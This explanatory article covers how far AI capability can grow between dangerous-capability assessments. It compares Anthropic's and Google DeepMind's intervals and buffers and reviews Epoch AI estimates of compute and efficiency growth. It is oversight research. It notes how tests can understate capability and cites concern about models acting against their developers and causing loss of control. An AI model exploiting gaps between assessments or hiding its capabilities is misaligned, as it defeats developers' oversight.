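# How far AI capability can rise between two dangerous-capability assessments

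## What a growth allowance is and why assessments need one

AI companies test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. Between these dangerous-capability assessments, a company continues training, and its models become more capable. A *growth allowance* is the margin the company keeps below a danger level so that its models do not pass that level before the next assessment.

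The danger level is a *capability threshold*, the point at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. One threshold in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The *assessment interval* is the gap between two scheduled assessments. Developers measure it in calendar time, multiples of training effort, or both.

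### Why developers test at intervals

The first version of the same policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), gives several reasons why testing cannot run continuously. Models come in discrete sizes, so a company moves straight from one to a much larger one. Testing a half-trained model takes extra work and can give misleading results, because the model has not yet been through the later stages of fine-tuning (a shorter round of further training that shapes or draws out particular behaviour). Finished models also need fine-tuning for the tests, because a commercial model may refuse a dangerous request even when it has the knowledge to answer it. A tester could then mistake the refusal for a lack of ability.

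Expert time is also scarce. Anthropic expected that before it released a model at its next safety level, world-class specialists would need to spend at least many dozens of hours per topic trying to make the model do harm. This estimate covers tests of the model's safeguards, not of its underlying capability, but Anthropic was also relying on outside biosecurity experts to develop its capability tests.

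Quick, simple tests can partly cover the period between full assessments. Anthropic proposed starting with something like a multiple-choice quiz and running the thorough assessment only if the model did well. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to light automated tests at trigger points, which they may define by time or training effort, and to a full assessment at least before a model goes on the market. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff check new versions of a model on general benchmarks, and a full assessment follows if performance has risen enough to undermine the earlier case for safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that, under rules of this kind, a jump in capability may already be larger than the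 developer's safeguards can handle by the time the developer notices it.

The objection in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* applies wherever a company has left no margin for capability to grow before it becomes dangerous. The company can use lightweight tests to detect that capability has risen, but by then it has no time to respond.

### How overshoot happens

*Overshoot* occurs when a model crosses a capability threshold between two assessments without its developer noticing. Suppose a developer tests a model in January and finds it below the threshold. In the spring it trains a larger successor with better methods, and the next assessment is in July. If the successor crosses the threshold in May, the developer spends two months storing the new model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) behind security meant for a weaker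 system. The developer's staff may also be using the model throughout those two months.

Testing every model before release does not fully solve this. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) accept that thorough tests of a finished model could catch a sudden rise in capability in time to prevent misuse, since the developer can withhold the model, provided nobody steals it first. They are more worried about a model that acts against its developer's intentions. Training such a model or using it internally could lead to a loss of control, so a test at the end of training may come too late. Anthropic's 2023 plan for an overshoot during training was to lock down access to the weights immediately, convene senior executives to decide whether to delete them, and then revise the policy, for instance by testing more often.

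*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical paper, formally models what a new round of testing adds. If the set of tests stays fixed and earlier results still hold, only the tests between the old capability level and the new one give new information. Nobody has yet examined that range, and it widens with every month of growth.

### What grows, and in what units

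Two inputs drive much of the growth. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Algorithmic efficiency* is higher when a developer needs less training compute to reach a given level of performance. *Effective compute* combines the two as the amount of training compute an older method would have needed to match the new model's performance. In an example from Anthropic's 2026 policy, tripling both compute and efficiency raises effective compute ninefold.

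An assessment interval measured in raw operations would miss half of that rise. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a dangerous capability can appear without an increase in total compute if developers find better algorithms or better ways to improve a model after its main training. Anthropic therefore measured its 2023 interval in effective compute and added a calendar-time limit to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

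Growth also appears in test scores. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, statistically combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Researchers often follow the *frontier*, the best score that any released model has reached by a given date. These measures track general ability, so a developer who uses them to set an allowance must also work out how a higher score translates into the particular capability that the threshold describes.

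### The inequality

Let C be the capability measured at the last assessment, T the capability threshold, and G the growth that will take place before the next assessment, all in the same units. Nobody knows G in advance, so the requirement has to be a probability:

P(C + G < T) ≥ p

Measured capability, C, plus growth over the interval between assessments must stay below the threshold, T, with a stated probability p. The growth allowance, A, is the amount that growth will not exceed with probability p. If C + A is below T, the requirement holds.

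Someone has to choose p. Google designs its early alerts to flag when a critical level "may be reached" before the next assessment, which doesn't specify a probability. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible model. It asks developers to argue that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed deployment period is below an acceptable level, for example 0.1%, with lower levels for worse outcomes and a fresh assessment before anyone extends the period. Crossing a capability threshold is not itself a catastrophe, so p need not be as high as 99.9%. But the developer should still choose p before seeing the result, and the assurance should expire on a known date.

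The EU code calls for something close to the distribution of G. Signatories estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. Under the European Commission's text, they can give this estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, with the assumptions behind it.

The growth allowance, G, covers only growth from one model to its successor. A developer has to make separate allowances for two other problems. First, tests can miss capability that a model already has. In an example Barnett and Thiergart cite, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow vulnerabilities (a common kind of software flaw) in one benchmark, then 71% on a single attempt after other researchers gave it better supporting software. Second, a released model can improve when people equip it with new tools. Clymer and colleagues suggest monitoring this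 progress and reassessing as it comes.

### Three ways to use the allowance

An *alert threshold* is a test result, set below the capability threshold T, that triggers action early. The distance between the two thresholds is the *safety buffer*, and the growth allowance is one part of it. Once the interval between assessments is fixed, the developer sets the alert threshold by subtracting the growth allowance, and whatever else the buffer has to cover, from T. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* includes a buffer to account for the gap between rounds of evaluation.

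The developer can also leave the alert where it is and shorten the interval between assessments. Capability grows less in three months than in six, so the developer should choose the longest interval whose allowance is still smaller than T − C, the remaining room. In its 2026 framework, Google says it may test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress is faster than the buffer allows for.

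The same calculation can cap the next training run by limiting how much the developer can increase effective compute before the expected gain uses up the room. Anthropic came near to this in 2023. It promised to forecast each model's capabilities before training, including the likelihood of reaching the next safety level, which is close to the quantity the inequality limits. But those forecasts were advisory. The binding commitment was to pause training if a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, whereas a cap would set the stopping point before the run began.

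Too large an allowance also causes problems. A low alert threshold triggers alerts for models that are far from dangerous. Anthropic would build new tests if an alert proved overcautious, and Google may update the alert threshold when a model remains far from the critical level. Shorter intervals between assessments take up more of specialists' time, and a cap on training delays a model that might have been harmless.

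### A toy example

Suppose an index could measure the dangerous capability directly, with the capability threshold at 100 points. If one developer's models gain exactly 12 points a year and are assessed every six months, they gain 6 points between assessments, so the growth allowance is 6 points. If the buffer had to cover only growth, the alert threshold would be 94 points.

To express the room in effective compute, suppose also that effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration. A ninefold increase then adds 12 points.

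| Score at assessment | Expected score six months later | Months until 100 points | Rise in effective compute that reaches 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 97 | 9 | 5.2 times |
| 94 | 100 | 6 | 3.0 times |
| 96 | 102 | 4 | 2.1 times |
| 98 | 104 | 2 | 1.4 times |

A model at 91 can wait for the next scheduled assessment. A model at 96 is also below the threshold, but its successor would cross it after four months and run for two more before anyone tested it. The developer can treat 96 as an alert and prepare the stronger safeguards now, bring the next assessment forward to less than four months away, or keep the next model under 2.1 times the effective compute of the last. The limit is 2.1 because the remaining 4 points are a third of the 12 points that a ninefold increase in effective compute adds, and the cube root of 9 is about 2.1. If the new run uses four months of improvements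 in methods, efficiency supplies a factor of about 1.4 (the cube root of 3), so raw training compute can rise by no more than another factor of 1.4.

Unlike in the example, real models land above and below the trend. If they do so about equally often, an allowance equal to average growth is too small about half the time. The developer needs a *prediction interval*, the range expected to contain a future observation, which is wider than the confidence interval for the trend line.

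An allowance based on past growth does not account for sudden jumps in capability. Barnett and Thiergart distinguish two ways an early-warning scheme can fail. First, the gap between the warning signs and the dangerous capability may be smaller than the developer expected, so the capability arrives before the next test. A larger allowance or a shorter interval between tests would help with that. Second, the warning signs and the dangerous capability may arrive together, perhaps because one breakthrough produced both, so no alert could have been triggered at a lower level. They consider the assumption that warnings come first poorly supported. They show that such a jump is possible but not how often one happens, which matters a good deal in deciding whether an allowance based on past growth is worth having.

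Finally, the example assumes that the developer knows its own growth rate. A company may have only a few comparable models in a *model family*, meaning models from one developer that share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale or version. It may therefore use the frontier's growth rate instead, which mixes releases from many companies. If the frontier gains 12 points a year, the allowance for a six-month interval is 6 points. If the company's own models gain 18 points a year, they will exceed that allowance after four months.

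## The intervals and buffers in developers' published policies

The toy example calculated the alert threshold from a known growth rate. The developers who wrote the first real policies had to choose an interval and a buffer without knowing the growth rate of any dangerous capability. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published specific multiples of effective compute. Both have since moved to looser rules, and Anthropic has explained why.

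### Anthropic's first policy: a 4x interval and a 6x buffer

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to assess its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including partway through a training run, and also every three months. To measure effective compute, it proposed tracking a score such as cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text it has not seen.

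Anthropic aimed to set its alert thresholds 6x below the capability thresholds in effective compute, so a model that only just triggered an alert would need about six times as much before it required the next level of safeguards.

The buffer has to be larger than the interval because a model rarely reaches the alert threshold on the day of a test. Suppose the capability threshold lies at 600 units of effective compute, which puts the alert threshold at 100. Anthropic tests a model at just under 100 units and gets no alert. The next test, at just under 400 units, triggers the alert, leaving a factor of about 1.5 before the model reaches the capability threshold. Anthropic said it made the buffer larger than the interval so that training could continue safely while staff ran the tests.

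This is the worst case, but if a test falls exactly at 100 units, the whole 6x buffer remains. If tests fall at random points relative to the 100-unit mark, the median alert comes at about 200 units, leaving a factor of 3. The buffer is about 2.6 doublings wide, and growth between tests can use up 2 of them.

How long a 1.5x buffer lasts depends on how long the model has already been training. On a fixed set of chips, training compute grows at a steady rate, so a 1.5x increase takes half as long again as the run so far. A run that reached the test point after 60 days would use up the buffer in another 30. Anthropic later set a goal of finishing a full assessment within about a month. The buffer is therefore just large enough for a two-month run, but too small for a shorter one unless training stops during the tests.

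### What else the buffer had to cover

Anthropic intended the buffer factor of 1.5 to cover the testing period and, together with some extra fine-tuning for the tests, to make up for the misleadingly low scores of partly trained models. If researchers later found that a released model could pass the danger tests, Anthropic expected that the buffer would usually leave some distance to the threshold, so it would not have to withdraw the model.

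A model could also gain almost 4x in effective compute and almost three months of fine-tuning improvements without setting off either trigger. If the effective-compute measure misses any of those improvements, the total rise between two tests can exceed 4x, and the excess reduces the 1.5x margin.

Anthropic's threshold accounted for some of the improvements that could be made to a model after testing. A model counted as dangerous if it already had the capability, or could gain it through further fine-tuning, prompting or tools for less than 1% of its training cost. This definition covered only techniques Anthropic knew of at the time, so the buffer still had to cover improvements from techniques invented in the months after a test.

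The company expected to tighten the scheme. It wrote that at higher safety levels it might assess models every 2x, or widen the buffer to allow for the pace of new techniques for fine-tuning and elicitation (drawing out everything a model can do). With a 6x buffer, a 2x interval would leave a worst-case margin of 3x instead of 1.5x, but would double the number of assessments.

Anthropic treated 6x as a target, with drawbacks to overshooting or undershooting it, and considered an alert overcautious if it went off more than 6x below the threshold.

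### Google DeepMind: a buffer as wide as the interval

Google DeepMind's version 1.0 aimed for an assessment at every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In a footnote, the company described effective compute as a measure that combines model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute using scaling laws, which are fitted curves relating a model's performance to its size, data and compute. It estimated that 6x corresponds to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large. If the extra compute is split evenly between a larger model and more data, each grows by the square root of 6, or about 2.4 times, which is near the top of that range.

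According to another footnote, Google DeepMind would choose tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within 6x, or three months of fine-tuning, of the critical level. This buffer is the same size as the interval between tests. In the example with a threshold at 600 units, a model tested at just under 100 units could reach almost 600 by its next test. The company would find out only as the model reached the threshold, leaving no time for the weeks that testing takes.

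The wording of the two policies weakens this point slightly. Google DeepMind wanted to be confident of at least 6x, so tests that models passed earlier would leave more room. Anthropic aimed for a distance of 6x, and its tests could miss in either direction. Google DeepMind's promise of confidence is also the closest either document comes to the probability p in the inequality, though the company gave it no value.

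If a model set off the alert before safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind could pause development. It could also add other protocols, such as more precise early-warning tests. Following a rough alert with a more precise test is sensible, because the test may show that the model is still far from the dangerous capability. But a developer that keeps training because of that result uses up the buffer, and with an interval this wide, little of it may be left.

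### Why Anthropic dropped the 6x figure

Anthropic's 6x buffer lasted about thirteen months. In an October 2024 review, available on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company listed where it had fallen short of its own rules. It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month limit, and some of them left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps before answering or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out makes a model look further from the threshold than it is, although Anthropic judged the risk of a large underestimate to be low.

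Anthropic admitted that, in one domain, it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the 6x buffer. It wrote that its techniques could not give confident predictions of the buffer, so it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions.

Anthropic's 2023 policy defined early signs of autonomous replication as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. To set an alert at one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach that level, a tester has to know what success rate a model with that much compute would achieve. Nobody had a model at the threshold, so the tester would have to extrapolate from weaker models and assume the trend held. Anthropic thought the gap posed minimal risk while capabilities were rising fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

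The new policy of October 2024 removed the 6x buffer, kept the 4x interval, and doubled the calendar limit from three months to six. Anthropic's changelog explained that the three-month schedule had pushed teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones and better methods. The change is reasonable if the longer interval produces better measurements, since a careful test every six months may reveal more than two rushed ones. But this reason concerns the testers' workload, not how much a model can improve in six months. If fine-tuning gains accumulate steadily, they can grow twice as large between tests under the new limit.

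By version 2.2 of its policy, published in May 2025, Anthropic had a two-stage procedure. Staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to be comprehensively assessed. A model qualified if it showed a 4x increase in effective compute on automated tests in risky domains, or if six months of fine-tuning and elicitation improvements had built up. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no metric for those improvements. It called effective compute a fairly new concept that it might replace, and was still looking for the best way to measure it.

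A model that met either condition went on to the comprehensive assessment, which included a forecast. Staff had to estimate how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve and how the model would perform on the same tasks when the next round of testing began. This is very close to estimating G, the growth before the next assessment. Anthropic called the estimates informal and said it wanted to improve them until people could rely on them for judgments about risk, which implies that they were not yet reliable enough for this in May 2025.

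Without a numerical buffer, Anthropic's staff had to argue convincingly that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. If they failed, the company would act as though the model had crossed it and bring in the stronger safeguards. In effect, the size of the buffer depended on how uncertain the testers were. Anthropic expected that there might be a substantial period in which it could neither show nor rule out that a model was close to a threshold.

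Anthropic reached something like this position in February 2026. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. To avoid relying on that judgment alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. A rule that depends on the testers' uncertainty doesn't require anyone to translate effective compute into a level of danger, but outsiders cannot tell how close a model is to the threshold.

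Version 2.2 also let the officer responsible for the policy limit further training if a model came out just below a threshold. The officer could set any limit below the default 4x, and it would apply until the stronger safeguards were in place. If a model needed security that the company did not yet have, Anthropic would pause any training run whose model reached the same effective compute as that model, which amounts to a limit of 1x.

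### Current rules: reports and releases

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the version in force since July sets no interval in effective compute and no numerical buffer. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has released and any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports.

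This schedule sets when reports are published but not when tests take place. Each report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Just before a new report appears, the latest regular report may therefore describe the models as they were almost seven months earlier.

Anthropic shortens the gap by publishing an extra, off-cycle analysis in two cases. The first is when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research, in which case it publishes within 30 days. The 30 days run from the determination, so they do not limit how long staff may already have been using the model. The policy does not quantify "significantly", whereas version 2.2 defined "notably more capable" as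 4x or six months.

In each Risk Report, Anthropic also reviews whether its decisions to use new models internally since the last report still appear reasonable. This review can uncover an overshoot after it has happened. For automated research, Anthropic says it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that would trigger milder safeguards. These would work as alert thresholds, but the July policy does not set any.

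Under its April 2026 framework, Google now carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, though it may make an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. Later versions need another full assessment only after a material rise in capability, which staff judge by benchmark scores and the model's origin, size, and types of input and output.

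Google's movable alert thresholds may now draw on expert judgment as well as test results. The buffer between an alert threshold and the critical level has to be wider when the next assessment is further away. This makes the buffer difficult to set when assessments depend on releases, because their timing then depends on the product schedule.

| Policy | When the developer assesses or reports | Size of buffer | Room left if the alert comes as late as possible |
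|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | Every 4x in effective compute and every three months | 6x | 1.5x |
| Google DeepMind, version 1.0 | Every 6x and every three months of fine-tuning, as an aim | At least 6x or three months | None guaranteed |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | After 4x or six months | No number | Cannot be calculated |
| Google, version 3.1 | Before a new model's first release, then after a material rise in capability | No number given for the alerts | Cannot be calculated |
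| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly greater capability or risk | No number | Cannot be calculated |

### The evidence behind the numbers

Neither company published data from which a reader could derive its multiples. Anthropic's argument for its 6x buffer was that it exceeded its 4x interval, but it gave no argument for the interval. Google DeepMind set its buffer equal to its 6x interval, which it also didn't explain. A third developer would find no basis in these policies for choosing between the two intervals. Neither company said how many months of growth it expected its multiples to represent.

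SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 100% for testing frequency because it was the only company to specify both a time interval and a compute interval. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less. OpenAI scored highest for explaining how it draws out a model's full abilities, but it did not specify both intervals.

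Companies earn these scores for stating an interval, whether or not it is short enough. Anthropic also earned its full marks for a rule that its July 2026 policy no longer includes.

SaferAI's broader criticism, which applies more directly to the buffers, is that no company had justified its thresholds in advance by showing that the safeguards attached to each one would keep the remaining risk within what the company considers acceptable. Nor had any company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. Without a stated probability, a developer cannot calculate a growth allowance even if it knows its growth rate exactly, because it has not decided how often it is prepared to be wrong.

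The developers concede much of this. Anthropic wrote in its changelog that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently the precise buffer to require, though it still aspired to make such predictions. Google says its risk assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. SaferAI accepts that published policies may not match internal practice, and that a company may loosen a commitment because it has learned the original was badly calibrated. It credits Anthropic with explaining its 2026 rewrite at length.

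The admissions are a good reason to distrust 6x as a measurement, but a weaker reason to publish no number. A developer could state a provisional buffer, record how much its models improved between assessments, and correct the figure when it proved wrong. An auditor with access to training records could check whether a company had tested after a 4x increase, even if 4x was a guess, but would struggle to show that it had failed to test after a "significant" one. Google's provision for progress that outruns its buffer is similarly vague, because Google does not say how it will measure the rate of progress or what rate would be too fast.

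## Measured growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency

To convert Anthropic's 4x interval or 6x buffer into months, a developer needs the growth rate of effective compute, which is the growth in training compute multiplied by the growth in algorithmic efficiency. Outside researchers know the growth of training compute to within a modest margin, but their estimates for algorithmic efficiency range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement each year.

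### How outsiders estimate training compute

Developers often do not publish how much compute they used, so researchers have to reconstruct it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the organisation's public database of models, describes two main methods. Epoch prefers to count operations from the design of the model and the amount of training data. For a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the rule of thumb is:

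training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens are the word fragments it processes during training, counted again each time the developer reuses them. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of the network, so only the parameters used for each token count.

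The other method estimates training compute from the hardware used. It multiplies the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed the chips reach in practice. Utilisation is usually 30–50% in large runs, because chips are idle while data arrives from memory or other chips. OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which can perform up to 125 trillion operations a second. Assuming 30% utilisation, Epoch estimates that the training took 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Assuming 50% instead would raise the estimate to 1.35 × 10²² FLOP, about 1.7 times as high.

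When neither method is possible, Epoch can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute and scores are both known. Epoch warns against using these estimates to study how scores depend on compute, because the estimates are themselves derived from scores. The same warning applies to using them to set a growth allowance.

Epoch AI gives each estimate a 90% error band, which is a factor of 3 either way for "Confident" entries, 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". Its GPT-4 estimate is Speculative because Epoch had only second-hand reports of the model's hardware and training time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch started from Anthropic's comments that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. This gave a central estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶. The Claude Opus 4 estimate of 1.5 ×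 10²⁶ FLOP is Speculative and rests largely on comparisons with other models whose compute is also uncertain.

These errors make it very hard to calculate growth from two models. If the errors are independent, the ratio between two Confident estimates is uncertain by a factor of about 4.7 in either direction, and the ratio between two Speculative ones by about 130. A fivefold rise over a year would barely exceed the uncertainty even between two Confident estimates. A trend through dozens of models is much more reliable because independent errors tend to cancel out, and an error that affects every model equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. Outsiders can therefore know the industry's growth rate quite well even if they know little about any one developer's latest model.

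### About five times a year

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4x to 6x), doubling every 5.2 months. Compute among the top five models rose about 10,000-fold over the whole period. At 4x to 6x a year, training compute grows 2.0x to 2.4x in six months.

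Estimates of annual growth in training compute have been stable. In 2024, Epoch AI recommended an estimate of 4x to 5x a year after finding similar trends among notable models, frontier models, top language models and leading companies' largest models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses about 5x a year for the most compute-intensive models.

The underlying database is incomplete, though. Epoch's notable-models list includes a model only if it meets a criterion such as heavy citation, wide use, high cost or state-of-the-art performance. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) expect this to exclude mainly smaller models. Models are also added a few months after release, so the paper, published in April 2025, leaves 2024 out of its trend fits. This delay matters more for a growth allowance because the most recent part of the trend is missing data.

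Kumar and Manning also found that total training compute across all the models in the list grew 6.3x a year from 2017 to 2023. In a separate model of chip supply and use, compute for all AI workloads grew only 3.4x a year. They gave the 3.4x figure three times the weight of the 6.3x figure and settled on 4.1x. These figures describe total compute rather than a single training run, but the largest run cannot outgrow the total supply for long.

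Part of the growth in training compute so far has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had risen about 1.4x a year since 2020, and argued that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On the existing trend, developers would reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If training time stopped rising and nothing replaced it, growth in training compute would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

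Spending gives a rough check on individual companies. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that by November 2026 Anthropic's compute spending was rising 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Epoch also estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. Together, these rates imply that computing power was growing roughly 6x a year at Anthropic and 4.5x at OpenAI. However, these budgets also pay for research experiments and serving customers, so they may not grow at the same rate as any training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced separate estimates of research, training and inference (running finished models) for the largest developers, but even a good estimate of a company's training budget would not show how much went into each model.

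Outsiders have very little information about the training compute of 2026's closed models. Epoch AI was already writing about Grok 4 in September 2025, and in July 2026 it still named Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. If the record had grown 5x a year between those dates, it would have reached about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Either the largest runs grew more slowly or nobody outside the companies could measure them, and it is unclear from published data which happened. A developer that assumes growth of 5x a year in late 2026 is relying partly on the trend among older models.

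### GPT-5 and reinforcement learning

A model can outperform another that was trained with more compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 performed better on many useful tasks, including coding. The comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch thought GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments were included, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

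GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern. Most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. A threefold rise over that period is only about 1.6x a year, whereas growth of 5x a year would have produced a rise of about 56x. The 5x figure describes the most compute-intensive models, some of which, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform the best models from competing companies.

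Epoch attributes this to OpenAI having moved its effort into *post-training*, the stage that follows *pre-training* on a very large body of text. Much of the new post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, such as in mathematics or programming, and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. Before about September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques then made post-training far more productive. Epoch illustrates this with an example in which $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training could match $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old kind.

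This roughly tenfold saving is larger than Anthropic's 6x buffer, and it came from a single change in method. Epoch describes the figure as a rough estimate that is based on limited data and varies with the benchmark. Even so, it is an example of growth that an assessment interval measured in raw compute would miss.

Reinforcement learning also makes training compute harder to count. The rule of six operations per parameter per token works when the amount of training text is known, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own attempts. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, and a developer may train the model on only some of its attempts. An outsider would need to know how many attempts the model made, how long they were and how many the developer trained it on. Hardware records are also harder to interpret, because chips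 may sit idle while a program or test runs.

Epoch's database records compute for fine-tuning in a separate column from its main training figure. When post-training took 1% of the compute, omitting it barely changed the total. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could scale up reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, and a total that excluded it would then be half the true figure. Epoch expected such rapid growth to last little more than a year, because post-training would soon take up much of the budget. It predicted that OpenAI would then return to larger runs and train GPT-6 with more compute than GPT-5.

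Synthetic data also makes it unclear what to count as training compute. If a large model writes training data for a small one, the small model's total could include or exclude the compute used for the large one. A developer can choose either convention but must use the same one in each assessment, or a change in counting method will look like growth in compute.

### Estimating efficiency from published models

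Training compute has a physical definition, but researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency from performance. This is difficult because a model from 2023 usually had both more compute and better methods than one from 2018, so either could account for more of its higher score.

The best-known early estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which used a regression on results from hundreds of language models to estimate how loss depended on model size, data and time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) reports the result as follows: the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.83 a year, for a total gain of 22,000x between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for efficiency gains of roughly 2x to 6x a year.

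Parker Whitfill, an economist, argued in 2025 that selection bias inflates the 22,000x total by about a factor of ten, because measured efficiency is correlated with the scale of the models people chose to train. Correcting for this would change a short-term allowance by much less than a factor of ten. Spread evenly over eleven years, 22,000x is about 2.5x a year, or 1.6x over six months, while 2,200x is about 2.0x a year, or 1.4x over six months.

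Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate compute from methods by comparing models that share a training recipe. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute with a fixed training recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. Models in the same family share a recipe, so the slope of a line fitted through them gives k. Ho and colleagues had enough data for three families of Meta's open models, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168.

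With k fixed, they could calculate b for every model whose training compute they knew. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. They left out distilled models, which learn partly from a larger model's outputs, because the compute of the final run does not reflect everything that went into them. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, so their central estimate is that efficiency improves about 6x a year.

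The result is very sensitive to k because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The LLaMA family alone gives 5x a year, with a 95% interval of 2x to 10x. LLaMA 2 gives 4x (1x to 10x), and LLaMA 3.1, whose k is only 0.12, gives 20x (7x to 50x). Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it. Their overall range of 1x to 50x runs from the lowest end of these intervals to the highest. They don't state a probability that it contains the true rate, so it is not a 95% interval.

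Other choices of method can raise or lower the estimate. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best recipes at each date, instead of those with the highest capability, they found 9x a year, with a range of 3x to 40x. Restoring the distilled models and adding the Qwen 2.5 family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave about 5x. They also estimated k from all models with known compute, which gave 2.7x a year at the frontier of capability, with a 95% interval of 1.1x to 6.5x. This method uses far more data, but it counts some gains from better recipes as gains from compute, so it probably underestimates efficiency growth.

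As a final check, they looked for later models that matched an earlier model's capability with less compute. Across ten overlapping bands of capability, the yearly saving in compute ranged from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x. They consider the method unreliable because each band had only 6 to 12 models, so one unusual model could change the result substantially.

The same equation gives an estimate of the step to GPT-5. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5, set to high reasoning effort, scored 2.65. At their average k, this is a rise of about 28x in effective compute, even though raw training compute probably fell. But OpenAI had already released o3, a reasoning model that scored 2.51, and the rise from o3 to GPT-5 is only about 2.3x. For an assessment interval, the relevant comparison is with the most capable model the developer has already assessed, which could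 give a very different answer from a comparison with the new model's direct predecessor by name.

### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

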